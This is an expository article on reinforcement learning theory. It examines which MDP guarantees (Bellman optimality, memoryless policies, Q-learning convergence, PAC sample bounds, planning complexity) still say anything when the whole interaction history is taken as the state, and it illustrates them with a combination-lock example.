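# What reinforcement learning guarantees still say when any process can be made Markov

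## How any process can be written as a Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, systems learn to act from rewards. Most of its theory concerns the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model in which the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. For MDPs, researchers have proved that a best way of acting exists, that certain learning methods find it, and that the reward lost while learning stays within known limits.

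Few real problems come as Markov decision processes (MDPs). A robot's camera misses whatever is behind the robot, and a customer's next purchase may depend on one made last year. The usual remedy is to add information to the state, such as the previous camera image, the date, or a count of earlier purchases. This works for every process if the state can hold the complete record of the interaction so far, because the state then contains the whole past. The theorems about MDPs therefore apply formally to every process, but whether they still guarantee anything depends on the theorem.

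### Agents, environments and states

The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. For a program that plays a video game, the action is a joystick movement, the observation is the next screen, and the reward is the change in score. The history at step t, written hₜ, is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to that point. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every history. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history.

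The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. To keep an endless sum finite, the theory usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the discounted return from step t is

rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the return cannot exceed 10. The value of a policy is its average return.

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a table of probabilities p(s′, r | s, a): the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. What makes it an MDP is the Markov property. Given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward:

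Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Most treatments also assume that p is the same at every step, a condition called stationarity. Neither stationarity nor the Markov property holds automatically. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, starts with environments that may depend on the entire history, then adds both conditions as assumptions, under which researchers have developed and analysed most methods.

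Chess nearly has the Markov property without modification. Against an opponent with a fixed way of playing, the position on the board is enough to predict what follows, apart from details such as who may still castle and which positions have already occurred. Wu (2023), in lecture slides for a course at MIT, uses the Atari game Breakout as an example of non-Markov dynamics, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Wu lists partial observation, the presence of other agents, and dynamics that change over time as common causes of non-Markov dynamics.

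A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP whose state is hidden from the agent, which receives only observations that depend on that state. Nguyen (2021), in *Converting POMDPs into MDPs Using History Representation*, remarks that papers commonly formulate an algorithm for MDPs and then test it on partially observable tasks without explaining why it should work there.

A lock has two buttons, left and right, and a screen that stays blank. It opens when an agent enters a fixed code of ten presses without a mistake. Each correct press raises the lock's progress by one level, and a wrong press sends it back to level 0. An episode lasts ten presses, after which the lock resets but the code stays the same. The reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. A single mistake therefore prevents the lock from opening in that episode, and an agent that presses at random will open it about once in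 1,024 episodes.

The agent has to choose at ten progress levels, 0 to 9. But the blank screen doesn't show the level, and the agent can only keep a record of its own presses. There is one possible record before the first press (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third, and so on up to 512 before the tenth. The agent may therefore have to choose at any of 1,023 histories, although the mechanism has only ten levels.

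### The whole history as the state

P(o, r | h, a) is the probability that the environment returns observation o and reward r after history h and action a. P can depend on h in any way, including on something that happened a thousand steps ago. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) starts from this setup and assumes neither the Markov property nor stationarity. If the environment has a hidden state, P is an average over the hidden states that are possible given h.

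Now let h itself be the state. The next state is the old one with the latest step written at the end, h′ = h a o r, and the transition probabilities are

T(h′, r | h, a) = P(o, r | h, a) if h′ = h a o r, and 0 otherwise.

To check the Markov property, condition on all the earlier states and actions as well as the present ones:

Pr(hₜ₊₁ = h′, rₜ₊₁ = r | h₀, a₀, …, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, hₜ, aₜ)
= Pr(hₜ₊₁ = h′, rₜ₊₁ = r | hₜ, aₜ) = T(h′, r | hₜ, aₜ).

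The earlier histories and actions drop out because hₜ already contains them. The remaining expression is T by definition. The resulting process, the history MDP, is stationary even if the environment changes from day to day, because the length of h gives the time elapsed.

The proof works for any process in which the environment's responses depend on the agent only through its actions. If part of the environment could inspect the agent's policy and respond to it, P would change with the policy, and no single MDP would describe the process.

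The drawback is that a history MDP is a tree, in which every state has exactly one predecessor and no path returns to an earlier state. It also grows exponentially. With two actions and ten possible answers, each history can be extended in 20 ways, so there are about ten trillion histories after ten steps. Nguyen points out that this growth makes it impractical to estimate reliably how good each history is. The lock has as few as 1,023 histories only because its screen never varies and its reward comes at the very end.

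*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) already notes that taking the history as the state is "always sufficient but not very useful", because an environment seen as a function of whole histories is hard or impossible to learn. The point also came up in *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about which models suit research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The opening post offered the agent's entire interaction history as a natural alternative to a finite set of states. One reply defended finite-state MDPs as useful but granted that any environment can count as an MDP with infinitely many states. Another pointed to Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which describes the same construction. The original poster concluded that the real disagreement was about finiteness rather than the Markov property.

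Any process can be written as a Markov decision process (MDP) if the state can be as large as we like, so we learn nothing about a process from the fact that some MDP models it. We learn about the process from how large the state has to be and who can observe it.

### Smaller states and their costs

A feature map φ assigns a state φ(h) to each history h, grouping together histories that share a state. The grouped process is an MDP when every history in a group gives the same probabilities for the next reward and the next group. If φ(h) = h, each group contains only one history, so the condition always holds. In practice, people keep much less of the history, and what they give up or have to supply depends on the map they choose.

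The simplest choice is a window of the last k observations and actions. Kaelbling gives early examples in *Finite-history-window Approach*. Lin and Mitchell used a fixed-width window to learn to balance a pole, and McCallum's "utile suffix memory" learned how wide a window it needed and did very well on a complex driving simulation. In Breakout, two frames help a lot because together they show the ball's direction. A window is inadequate when older information matters. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the kept observations a "pseudo-state" and warns that missing information, possibly from long before, can bias the learning algorithm.

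The window may have to cover the whole history, as it does with the lock. Suppose the correct button is always the left one, and the agent has pressed nine times, the last eight of them left. One more left press opens the lock if the first press was also left, but nothing will open it if the first press was right. A window of eight presses is the same in both cases, so the window has to hold all nine to predict the reward.

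When an environment changes with time, the natural approach is to add the time to the state. If the transition probabilities at time t are pₜ(s′, r | s, a), then the transition probabilities from the pair (s, t) are fixed. This multiplies the number of states by the number of time steps, and in a run that never restarts, no pair occurs twice because t only increases. Wu's slides mention an easier case, in which the dynamics change in a regular cycle. Adding the hour of the day instead of the full date may then be enough, and it multiplies the number of states by 24. Neither addition helps if the changes depend on something other than time, such as what the agent did last week.

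A thrown ball is the standard example of a state that needs one more variable. Predicting where it goes next requires its velocity as well as its position, or its positions at two consecutive moments, as Hutter observes in the 2009 paper. This requires an extra sensor or a short memory, and using memory can add error. For example, two positions a hundredth of a second apart, each accurate to a millimetre, give a velocity that may be off by 20 centimetres per second. Hutter's other example is a trial of treatments whose success rates are unknown. The order of the results is irrelevant, so a count of successes and failures is enough. After n patients on a single treatment, there are n + 1 possible counts, compared with 2ⁿ possible sequences.

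In a POMDP the agent can keep a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and the reward, if the agent receives it, counts as part of the observation. The new belief depends only on the old one, the action and the observation, which is why beliefs form an MDP (they are one kind of information state, a summary that suffices to predict the next reward and its own next value). But a belief has as many components as there are hidden states, and nobody can update it without knowing p and O. For an agent that knows the lock's code, the belief puts all its weight on one level, and ten beliefs cover everything. An agent that does not know the code has to spread its belief over 1,024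 possible codes, and each failed episode rules out exactly one of them.

One can also assume a "true" state that is complete and Markov but that the agent cannot observe. The lock's mechanism is fully deterministic given its level and the button pressed, yet from outside, a left press after a blank screen occasionally opens it and mostly does nothing. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) explains that deterministic Markov dynamics on the full state can look random and non-Markov on a smaller one, and that putting the memory back into the state restores the Markov property. Assuming a true state causes no formal problem, but a theorem about the best policy over the true states may concern a policy the agent cannot follow. "Press the correct button for the current level" is such a policy, because an agent facing a blank screen cannot tell which level it is on.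 The agent can act only on its agent state, the summary of the history that it actually keeps, whether or not that summary is Markov. The two kinds of state are confused often enough that *Position* (2026), which argues for systems that go on learning after deployment, explicitly separates the agent's compression of its history from the state of an MDP.

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore describe the search for a Markov state as ordinary scientific practice. Observers start with the variables they can measure, find patterns that those variables leave unexplained, and postulate more variables until the dynamics are Markov. Shalizi and Moore argue that any process becomes Markov if two histories count as the same state whenever they give the same probabilities for the future. They call these groups of histories causal states, and show that no coarser grouping keeps all the predictive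 information. Applied to the lock, where predictions also depend on the presses still to come, this grouping reduces 1,023 histories to 19 states: one before the first press, and two before each of the other nine, depending on whether there has been a mistake.

| State | Values at which the agent must choose | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1 | Nothing, but it does not predict the reward |
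| Progress level | 10 | A view of the mechanism, or the code |
| Number of presses, and whether any was wrong | 19 | The code |
| Progress level and number of presses | 55 | A view of the mechanism, or the code |
| All presses so far | 1,023 | Memory |

Each of the ten levels determines which button is correct, and the level and button together determine the next level and the reward. But the level does not determine how many presses remain, so an exact account of the episode also needs the count, which gives the 55 pairs.

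The top row of the table shows the opposite problem, a state that is Markov because it contains almost no information. Shalizi and Moore note that one could lump everything into a single state and correctly predict staying in that state forever. The blank screen is predictable in the same way. Only the requirement that a state also predict the reward rules it out, so a Markov state may omit anything the reward doesn't reflect.

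In an arbitrary environment, grouping histories may not reduce the number of states. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the history is a sufficient statistic about the past in the general problem, and no simpler one exists. Using the history as the state has both the appeal and the weakness of not depending on any fact about the lock, as every smaller state in the table does.

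### How a guarantee becomes empty

The definition of an MDP doesn't limit the number of states or require that any state recur, but theorems usually add such conditions. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) criticize the added assumptions that there are finitely many states or that earlier states can be reached again. They stress that moving from MDPs to POMDPs would not meet their objection, because the same assumptions would carry over. History MDPs satisfy the definition but generally not the added conditions. A theorem can therefore give a useful guarantee when the states are the lock's levels but not when they are its histories, and this can happen in three ways.

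Its premises may be impossible to meet. Some learning theorems require the agent to try every action in every state again and again, and in a single unbroken run a history that has occurred can never occur again. (The lock restarts, so its 1,023 histories do recur. It takes patience, but the premise is within reach.)

When each history counts as a state, the bound may be no better than the trivial one. A two-button lock with a 100-press code and 100 presses per episode has about 10³⁰ histories. A guarantee of at most one mistake per state is quite strong if the states are the lock's 100 levels, because it allows at most 100 mistakes. If the states are histories, the same guarantee allows a mistake in every episode anyone will ever run.

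A guarantee's conclusion may also hold for every policy. Take the claim that some reward function makes a given policy the only best one. If rewards may depend only on the level, the number of presses and the button, the claim is false for any policy that presses different buttons after two histories with the same level and count. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the claim is true for all 2¹⁰²³ of the lock's deterministic policies, because a reward of 1 for each press the given policy would make and 0 for any other makes that policy the only best one.

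A theorem may also still hold unchanged. If there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards, and the discount factor is below 1, every environment has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Hutter's 2014 paper starts from this result, which does not depend on how many histories there are or on whether any of them recurs.

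## Bellman equations and optimal policies when the state is the whole history

Most results about optimal policies rest on the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. It splits the return into the next reward and everything that comes after. The equation concerns the Q-value of an action, the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking that action and then following a given policy. Write q(s, a) for the Q-value in an MDP when the agent acts optimally from the next step on, and Q(h, a) for the same quantity after a history h. Then

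q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)]

Q(h, a) = Σ P(o, r | h, a) [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(h a o r, a′)]

The first sum runs over next states and rewards, and the second runs over observations and rewards. An optimal policy always takes an action with the largest Q-value. That largest Q-value is the optimal value of the state, v(s), or of the history, V(h).

The equations look alike, but Hutter points out that the second is not a self-consistency equation. In the first, the next state s′ may be one the agent has already visited, so the unknown values constrain one another. In the second, the history on the right-hand side is always one step longer than the history on the left.

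A lock with a three-press code shows the difference. Suppose that it pays 1 when it opens, drops back to level 0, and goes on accepting presses for ever. If the agent knows the code and γ = 0.9, the optimal values of the three levels satisfy

v(0) = 0.9 v(1), v(1) = 0.9 v(2), v(2) = 1 + 0.9 v(0).

Substituting gives v(0) = 0.81 + 0.729 v(0), so v(0) is about 2.99. With histories, the same substitution gives V(h₀) = 0.81 + 0.729 V(h₃), where hₙ is the history after n correct presses. V(h₃) is a new unknown, and expanding it brings in V(h₆), then V(h₉), and so on without end. We could stop if we knew that V(h₃) = V(h₀), but that is a fact about the lock that the history equation doesn't contain.

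*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats history-based problems as crucially different from the other countably infinite MDPs in the literature because no history repeats.

### What survives

The optimal values are still unique. Suppose two bounded functions solve the equation, and the largest gap between them is D. When each is substituted into the right-hand side, averaging over outcomes and taking the best action cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γD. Substitution leaves a solution unchanged, so D ≤ γD, and D must be 0. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out these steps for a finite table of states and actions, but none of them needs a state to recur. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives the corresponding result for histories, that the optimal values are the only bounded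 solution.

The boundedness condition matters more here than in a finite MDP, where every function of the state is bounded. Adding γ⁻ᵗ to the optimal value of every history of length t gives a false solution that still satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere, because the discount exactly cancels the growth. With γ = 0.9, this solution exceeds the optimal value by 1 at the start, by 2.9 after ten steps and by about 38,000 after a hundred. Checking the equation at individual histories would never reveal the error, but comparing the values with the largest possible return would.

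An optimal policy still exists if there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that any discount weights with a finite sum are enough, not just powers of γ. Some condition of this kind is necessary. In one of their examples, an agent can wait or cash in, and cashing in after t steps of waiting gives a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2). With γ = 0.9, the best plan is to wait two steps and take 3/4. Without discounting, waiting one more step before cashing in always earns slightly more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. A finite MDP couldn't represent this environment, because the reward for cashing in changes with every step of waiting.

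Lattimore and Hutter use the same example to show how an agent can fail when its preferences change over time. An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now. When the next step comes, it prefers to wait again, and it ends up with nothing. The Bellman equation rules this out by assuming that the agent will still want to carry out its plan when it reaches the longer history. Extending a result of Strotz, Lattimore and Hutter show that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far ahead the reward lies, this assumption holds only for geometric discounting, the powers of γ used here.

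Finally, the optimal policy can be deterministic. A random choice between actions is worth the average of their Q-values, and an average can't exceed its largest term. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), calling such a policy optimal means that it achieves the highest possible value after every history, even those it would never reach.

The theorem about deterministic policies holds for one fixed environment, so it doesn't apply when the environment depends on the policy. For example, an opponent who knows the agent's policy and sets the code of a three-press lock can make any deterministic policy fail in a single episode. Pressing at random opens the lock with probability 1/8 whatever the code. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that, for this kind of problem with n possible environments, a random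 mixture of at most n deterministic policies is enough.

### Solving a three-press lock both ways

When the interaction ends after a fixed number of steps, the Bellman equation over histories is no harder to use than the ordinary one over states. It can be solved by backward induction. The longest histories have no future, so their values follow directly from the last reward. Those values are then used to compute the values of histories one step shorter, and so on back to the start.

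In this version of the three-press lock, each episode lasts three presses, the code is left, right, right, and γ = 0.9. The table gives the optimal value at each point where the agent must choose a press, with L for left and R for right.

| Presses so far | Values of histories | Values of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | LR: 1; LL, RL and RR: 0 | Level 2: 1; levels 1 and 0: 0 |
| 1 | L: 0.9; R: 0 | Level 1: 0.9; level 0: 0 |
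| 0 | Empty history: 0.81 | Level 0: 0.81 |

Both calculations give a value of 0.81 at the start and the same three presses. There are seven histories but six combinations of level and press count, because LL and RR both leave the lock at level 0 with one press to go. With ten presses, there would be 1,023 histories and only 55 combinations.

According to the opening post of *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, the main benefit of a finite-state MDP is that once the agent has stored the value of a state, it does not have to work out again what to do from there, however it arrives. In a tree of histories, only one path leads to each state, so a stored value never saves any work.

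The calculation also requires knowing the code. If the agent instead considers all eight codes equally likely and has only one episode, every policy opens the lock with probability 1/8, so all 128 deterministic policies are optimal. The existence theorem still holds, but it doesn't help the agent choose between the buttons.

### Policies that use only the current state

A classical theorem holds that an agent in an MDP can do just as well without remembering how it reached the current state. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) considers systems with finitely many states and policies that may use all past states and actions. It shows that for any such policy, there is a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state and the time, that gives each state-action pair the same probability at every step as the original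 policy does.

The proof constructs the memoryless policy by having it take each action in state s at time t with the conditional probability that the original policy takes that action, given that it is in s at time t. The two policies have the same joint distribution over states and actions at time 0. If they have the same joint distribution at one step, the transition probabilities give them the same distribution over states at the next, and the construction then gives them the same joint distribution over states and actions there.

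The usual measures of performance, such as expected discounted cost and average cost, depend only on these probabilities, as Feinberg, Mandava and Shiryaev (2020) explain in *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes*. So for a given starting distribution, the best memoryless policy does as well as the best policy of any kind.

Mahajan's *Structural results for MDP* proves a deterministic version for problems with a fixed number of steps. At the last step, the past affects the remaining cost only through the current state, so each state has an action that is best whatever came before. Once the last action depends only on the current state, the same argument applies to the step before it, and so on back to the first.

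The ten-press lock has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies over histories, but an agent that can see the lock's level can find an optimal one by searching only the 2⁵⁵ policies over levels and press counts.

When the state is the whole history, a policy that uses only the current state can use the whole past, so every policy is memoryless. Derman and Strauch's construction still works, but the policy it produces takes each action after history h as often as the original policy does. The two policies are therefore the same, and the theorem says only that every policy does as well as itself.

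The optimality guarantee is still informative when the state holds only some of the past. For example, an agent that wants the best chance of reaching a target total may have to gamble if it is behind and play safe if it is ahead, so it needs to know its total so far as well as the ordinary state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a "stock", one extra number that the agent keeps as a running account of past rewards. It proves that, for suitable objectives and any given policy using the full history, some policy using only the state and the stock is no worse. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) uses a similar division more generally, with one part of the summary of the past for the dynamics and another for the return.

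If each action takes effect m steps late, adding the m pending actions to the state restores the Markov property but multiplies the number of states by up to |A|ᵐ, where |A| is the number of actions. The agent doesn't need this larger state, because a policy that depends only on the time and one observed state can reproduce the behaviour of a policy that uses the full history. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) proves this by extending a theorem for the case without delay, which it credits to Puterman's textbook.

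### The cost of planning

Backward induction takes little computation when there are few states. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes that the work grows as K⁴ if the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K. At each step, the planner sums over the possible next states for each state and action. For K = 20, that is 160,000 operations.

Over the same 20 steps, a history tree with only two actions and two observations reaches (2 × 2)²⁰ histories, or about 1.1 × 10¹². *DESPOT* (2016) calls this the "curse of history" and presents a POMDP planning method that searches a sparse approximation of the tree. The method ran fast enough to steer an autonomous golf cart among pedestrians. It is guaranteed to perform near-optimally with a small tree when some near-optimal policy has a short description.

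An MDP can be solved in time polynomial in its size. This is formally true of a history MDP too, but its size is the number of histories. It is more informative to measure difficulty against the size of the original problem, which for a POMDP may be a few short tables of probabilities and a horizon. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that, by this measure, exact finite-horizon planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That much memory is enough because a planner can explore the tree one branch at a time and keep only the current branch, but hardly anyone expects a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems.

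Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, even with unlimited computation in advance, an agent probably could not follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it acts. Planning remains PSPACE-hard even without sensor noise, when each hidden state always produces the same observation. If there are no observations, as with the lock's blank screen, the problem is NP-complete. A policy is then a fixed sequence of actions whose value is easy to calculate, but finding the best sequence is hard in general.

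Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP with no fixed end, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. This is true even with discounting, where an optimal policy is certain to exist.

Discounting makes it possible to approximate the optimal value, because distant rewards contribute little to it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, ignoring everything after N steps changes the value by at most 10 × 0.9ᴺ, so 66 steps are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, though with two actions and two observations there are about 5 × 10³⁹ histories of that length. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses such truncation to test whether the value exceeds a threshold c. The procedure tries longer and longer horizons and stops once the truncated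 value exceeds c by more than the possible error. Reversing the comparison gives a test for values below c, but neither test stops if the value is exactly c.

Without discounting, a reward far in the future can count as much as one now, and Madani and colleagues showed that even approximating the optimal value is undecidable in general. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm for a restricted class of POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. The algorithm approximates the best probability of reaching a goal to any accuracy by unfolding the possible beliefs into a finite tree. It takes triply exponential time, and it is not known whether a much faster algorithm exists.

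## Learning guarantees that depend on returning to the same state

To solve a Bellman equation directly, an agent needs to know the environment's probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each pair of a state and an action. Whenever it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates the entry for that pair:

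Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The bracket is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, but it uses the one outcome that occurred instead of an average over all outcomes. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the bracket's value. One outcome gives a noisy estimate of the average, so in general the entry becomes accurate only if the agent keeps returning to the same state and trying the same action.

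### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992) prove in *Q-Learning* that the learned Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. They assume an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair, the step sizes on successive tries must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/(n + 1) on the nth try meets both conditions. The infinite sum lets an entry recover from any starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die away.

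Their proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state from one step, and the cards are stacked with the latest on top. To take action a in state s, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, accepts it with a probability equal to that card's step size, and keeps searching if they reject it. After accepting a card, the player collects its reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. A player who reaches the bottom collects the table's initial value and stops.

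Watkins and Dayan show that the entries in the Q-learning table are exactly the optimal Q-values of this game. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment, because the stack contains more and more cards for every state-action pair. Without this growth for every pair, the game need not resemble the environment. They concede that requiring infinitely many tries may seem strong, but add that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker condition.

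When the states are histories, whether the premises hold depends on whether the process restarts.

| Premise | One unbroken run | Restarts after H steps |
|---|---|---|
| Markov property | Holds | Holds |
| Bounded rewards | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Finitely many states | Fails | Holds, with finitely many observations and rewards |
| Infinitely many tries of each pair | Fails | Can hold |
| Step sizes that add up to infinity for each pair | Fails | Can hold |

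### One unbroken run

No history recurs in a run that never restarts, so each history-action pair has at most one step size. That step size is less than 1, so the sum cannot be infinite.

An agent could still run the algorithm. When it updates the entry for history h, it has only just arrived at the next history h′, whose entries still have their initial values Q₀. The update is therefore

Q(h, a) = (1 − α) Q₀(h, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q₀(h′, a′)]

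and it is final. In the card game, the player finds one card for h, and there is no card for h′ underneath it. No reward ever affects an entry more than one step back. Nor does any reward affect the agent's behaviour through the table, because the agent always chooses between entries that it has not yet updated. After a million presses on a lock that never resets, the table has a million updated entries, and the agent will not consult any of them again.

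Watkins and Dayan note that the theorem still holds when a step starts somewhere other than where the last one ended. An agent with a simulator that can return to any earlier history could therefore try actions from that history repeatedly, which is impossible in a single run. Most environments don't allow this, but many do restart.

### Runs that restart

The ten-press lock has 1,023 histories and two buttons, so a table with an entry for each history and button has 2,046 entries, compared with 110 if the state is the lock's level and the number of presses so far. Because the lock resets, an agent that presses buttons at random tries every entry infinitely often, and the theorem applies in full.

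Suppose all entries start at zero. Each update uses only the entries for the next history, so the reward moves back through the table by at most one press per episode. The first opening takes 1,024 episodes on average and raises the entry for the tenth correct press. The entry for the ninth rises the next time the agent gets the first nine presses right, which takes another 512 episodes on average, and the entry for the eighth takes 256 more. Raising all ten entries therefore takes an average of 1,024 + 512 + … + 2 = 2,046 episodes. After that, an agent that always presses the button with the larger entry will open the lock.

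An agent that sees the levels can watch which button raises the level. Any mistake shows it the correct button for that level, so at most ten episodes fail before it knows the whole code. An agent that sees only a blank screen and its own presses has no comparable strategy. Seeing the levels would not speed up an agent that presses at random, because it would still get all ten presses right only once in 1,024 episodes on average.

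The usual analysis of Q-learning's convergence rate is far more pessimistic. Szepesvari's *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* considers state-action pairs sampled from a fixed distribution and lets R be the probability of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common. If γ is above 1/2 and R(1 − γ) is below 1/2, the error after t steps shrinks like 1/t raised to the power R(1 − γ).

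With histories as states, the first press of each episode falls under one of two entries and the last under one of 1,024, so R is at most 1/512 however the agent behaves. With γ = 0.9, the power is then at most 0.0002, and halving the error bound takes about 10¹⁵⁴¹ times as many steps. With levels and press counts as states, the last press falls under one of only 20 entries, and R is at most 1/10.

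With A actions, O possible observations (including rewards) and H steps per episode, the agent must choose an action at 1 + AO + (AO)² + … + (AO)ᴴ⁻¹ different histories. A convergence theorem can apply however large this number is, as long as it is finite, but if a theorem states how many episodes learning takes, that figure depends on the number of histories.

### How many episodes a learner needs

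Such theorems usually take the form of a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected reward per episode is within ε of the best possible. For an MDP with S states and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, cite a standard result by Dann and Brunskill. The number of episodes it requires is of order

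S × A × (a power of H) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. Jiang and colleagues also show that some MDPs require about SAH/ε² episodes, so a better proof could not remove the factor S for MDPs in general.

If we solve the bound for ε and ignore the factors of H and the logarithms, which only weaken the guarantee, the guaranteed ε after K episodes is about √(SA/K). The total reward lies between 0 and 1, so every policy is within 1 of the best, and the bound is trivial until K exceeds SA, the number of entries in the table.

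| Presses in the code | Entries, using level and press count | Entries, using histories | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,097,150 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With histories as states, the number of entries is always about twice the number of codes. By the time the bound falls below 1, an agent that worked through the codes in order could have tried nearly all of them twice, so the guarantee is useless for the lock with these states, however long the code is. With levels and press counts as states, the bound falls below 1 after about a hundred episodes for the ten-press lock and about ten thousand for the 100-press lock (more with the factors of H restored).

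### Why a better algorithm would not help

An algorithm designed for the tree structure of history MDPs might do better than the general bound in some cases, but not on the blank-screen lock. If all 1,024 codes are equally likely, each failed episode rules out only one, so no agent has a better than even chance of opening the lock within 511 episodes, whatever it uses as its state.

Researchers have proved the same for POMDPs in general, using locks of this kind as the hard cases. The lock in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) has only four hidden states, two good and two bad. One action at each step keeps the process in the good states, and any other action moves it to the bad states for the rest of the episode. Until the last step, the agent sees one of two symbols at random, with equal probability in good and bad states,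 so the symbols carry no information about the state. Only the final observation shows whether the process ended in a good state.

The agent therefore faces Aᴴ⁻¹ possible action sequences and can test one per episode. Jin and colleagues conclude that any algorithm needs on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹ episodes to have an even chance of coming within 1/4 of the best policy. The difficulty doesn't come from a complicated mechanism, since there are four hidden states however long the episode is. It doesn't come from having too few symbols either, because the problem is just as hard when Jin and colleagues split one of the two symbols into four interchangeable ones, which gives more observations than hidden states.

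Learning can still require a number of episodes exponential in H when the agent has an easier goal or extra information. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) shows this in two settings, using POMDPs with deterministic transitions and 2H hidden states. In the first, the agent only has to match the best policy that depends only on the current observation. In the second, it receives a list of Aᴴ candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct. In both settings, every algorithm fails with probability at least 1/3 on some such POMDP unless it has at least a constant times Aᴴ/ε² episodes. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes when transitions are deterministic and the correct Q-function is on the list and depends only on the current observation and action.

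Some environments therefore can't be learned without the exponential amount of data needed when every history is treated as a separate state. The history MDP provides no way to tell those environments from easier ones.

### Bounds that count something other than states

Suppose the lock's screen lights up after one press in ten, at random, and shows the current level. Because the screen may be blank or lit after every press, the number of histories at which the agent may have to choose rises from 1,023 to 349,525. Yet the lock is much easier to open, because the agent can work out the buttons in order, pressing the ones it knows and then trying left. On average it waits ten episodes for the screen to light up after the press it is testing, so it needs fewer than 100 episodes for the whole code. For a 100-press code, it needs fewer than 1,000, while with a blank screen it would need around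 10³⁰.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, use a condition that captures this difference. Let b and b′ be two beliefs about the hidden state, and let Ob and Ob′ be the distributions over observations that they imply. The POMDP is γ-observable (this γ has nothing to do with discounting) if, for all pairs of beliefs at every step,

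‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. In other words, beliefs that differ must lead to observations that differ. A permanently blank screen has γ = 0, because all beliefs predict the same thing. A screen that always shows the level has γ = 1. If it lights up one time in ten, the differences shrink to exactly a tenth, so γ = 0.1.

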